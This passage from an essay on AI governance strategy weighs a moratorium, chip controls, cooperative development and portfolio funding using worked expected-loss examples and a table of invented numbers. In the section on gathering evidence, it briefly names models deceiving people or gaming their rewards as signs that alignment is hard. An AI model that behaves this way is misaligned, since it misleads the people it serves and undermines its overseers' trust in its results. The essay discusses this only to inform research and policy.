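One reader on LessWrong objected that we can't choose a strategy as if we knew which case we were in. The reader argued that even a modest chance that alignment is hard favors a moratorium, because a misaligned AI would do much more damage than a delay. Suppose a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, a halt counts as a loss of 5, and hard alignment without a halt always ends in catastrophe. If a halt always prevented the catastrophe, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance that alignment is hard exceeded 5%.

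One of the analysis's authors agreed that uncertainty favors a moratorium more than their table suggests, but replied that an attempted moratorium could partly fail, slowing the most careful developers and letting a careless one take the lead. Suppose the chance that alignment is hard is 20%, so doing nothing means an expected loss of 20, and that a failed attempt raises the chance of catastrophe to 30%. Attempting a moratorium is then better only if its chance of working is above 40%. The reader's argument still holds for people who think governments are likely to succeed, but is much weaker for those who think they will probably fail.

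A second reader shared the worry of a critic of Plan A about efficient methods that need little hardware, and thought success nearly impossible without control over personal computers everywhere. The first reader compared controlling chips to controlling pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that people can turn into methamphetamine. The second replied that some pseudoephedrine always gets past the controls, and that with AI a single failure could be fatal. The first answered that this is true only if a few chips are enough to build superintelligence, and that this should remain impossible for many years after a multibillion-dollar project can build it. The second also worried about weaker systems, since a malicious person with a moderately capable model might make a biological weapon. If that is right, defense would still be needed even if all large training runs stopped.

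The first reader also criticized strategic advantage for speeding up an arms race. The author agreed that this is a serious drawback and said the strategy makes sense only if a race is probably unavoidable.

### Choosing before the answers are in

Some strategies are easier to abandon than others. SammyDMartin and colleagues think a country can move from cooperative development to an arms race or a moratorium, but can hardly back out of an arms race it has started. A moratorium could give way to cooperative development, although chips may have improved so much by then that AI would advance very suddenly. They therefore suggest cooperative development as the default when people are uncertain and circumstances allow it. If advanced AI is near and alignment is hard, this default could waste the only years available, unless governments use them to prepare the inspections that a halt would need.

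Evidence about how hard alignment is would be valuable for the same reason. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government project to build very capable AI spend significant time and money finding this out. Alignment is probably harder if developers keep struggling to stop models from deceiving people or gaming their rewards, and probably easier if their fixes continue to work as models grow. The project would set measures of progress in advance and could halt if it wasn't on track.

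In the example above, with a 20% chance that alignment is hard and a halt that always works, the best choice without more evidence is to halt, at a loss of 5. If researchers could first find out for certain whether alignment is hard, governments would halt only in the one case in five where it is, for an average loss of 1. The knowledge would therefore be worth 4. Real evidence is far less clear, and the evidence from 2026 points both ways. If governments wait for certainty, the near case may also arrive before they have it.

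### Whether "do everything" is a plan

The blog post *Foundational Beliefs* concludes that people need a portfolio of strategies, because no fixed plan works in every future. A treaty to pause AI may be a good option in some circumstances but not if the United States and China are at war. *Foundational Beliefs* distinguishes work that is useful in many futures, such as making AI companies more transparent, from work that is vital in some and irrelevant in others, such as designing inspections for a pause. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a research portfolio that covers assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. It now gives societal resilience its own section because incidents of misuse and malfunction have increased.

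One objection to a portfolio is that a list with everything on it doesn't help anyone choose. A critic of *Path to Victory*, a post about separate groups each contributing parts of a plan, called its approach "one level of abstraction above a plan". Convergence Analysis likewise requires a strategy to tell people what to do. A portfolio doesn't meet that requirement if every organization can use it to justify whatever it was already doing.

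A strict order of priorities can still work if it is based on what the next unit of effort would achieve. The table below uses invented numbers for how much $10 million would reduce risk in each of four cases. It averages them twice, first with all four cases equally likely, and then with a 55% chance of the near and hard case and 15% for each of the others.

| Project | Near, easy | Near, hard | Distant, easy | Distant, hard | Equal odds | Mostly near and hard |
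|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing AI developers | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Inspection devices | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Alignment theory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

With equal odds, the first $10 million should go to security. If a second $10 million spent on the same project achieves half as much, more security funding would add only 1.25. The next $10 million should then go to inspection devices and the $10 million after that to alignment theory, before security gets any more. Strictly ranking the options for each new unit of effort therefore produces a mixed portfolio. If evidence makes the near and hard case more likely, inspection devices move to the top and alignment theory falls well behind, so a funder would know what to cut.

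Priorities can also be set without precise numbers. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a set of policy proposals for Europe, tested twenty options in five AI scenarios and judged how urgent, politically feasible and difficult each was. All twenty perform well in every scenario, but the proposals still single out six actions as the most urgent. Convergence Analysis prefers measures that serve several strategies, such as raising public awareness of the risks or strengthening the organizations that work on AI governance. If there are few such measures, it would consider committing fully to one strategy or to a few compatible ones.

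Compatibility matters because some projects undermine others. In a comment on *AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory*, one reader argues that many steps toward faster defensive technology hinder the creation of an "AI Leviathan", a powerful AI system or agency that would enforce safety worldwide. The reader wants people to drop those steps until technology favors defense. This won't persuade anyone who doesn't want a Leviathan, but the two projects do conflict. Similarly, a government that races for strategic advantage makes a joint moratorium harder to reach, so it can't sensibly fund both as if they were independent. Measures like security at AI developers and an inventory of chips conflict with very little and can go ahead while people argue about the rest.

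*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* observes that no single actor has authority over all the areas involved, although a good response needs those areas to work together. A large funder or a government can still compare its own projects in this way and check which projects others have left out. Without that check, ten organizations that each choose the top project in the same table would all pay for security, and nobody would build the inspection devices.
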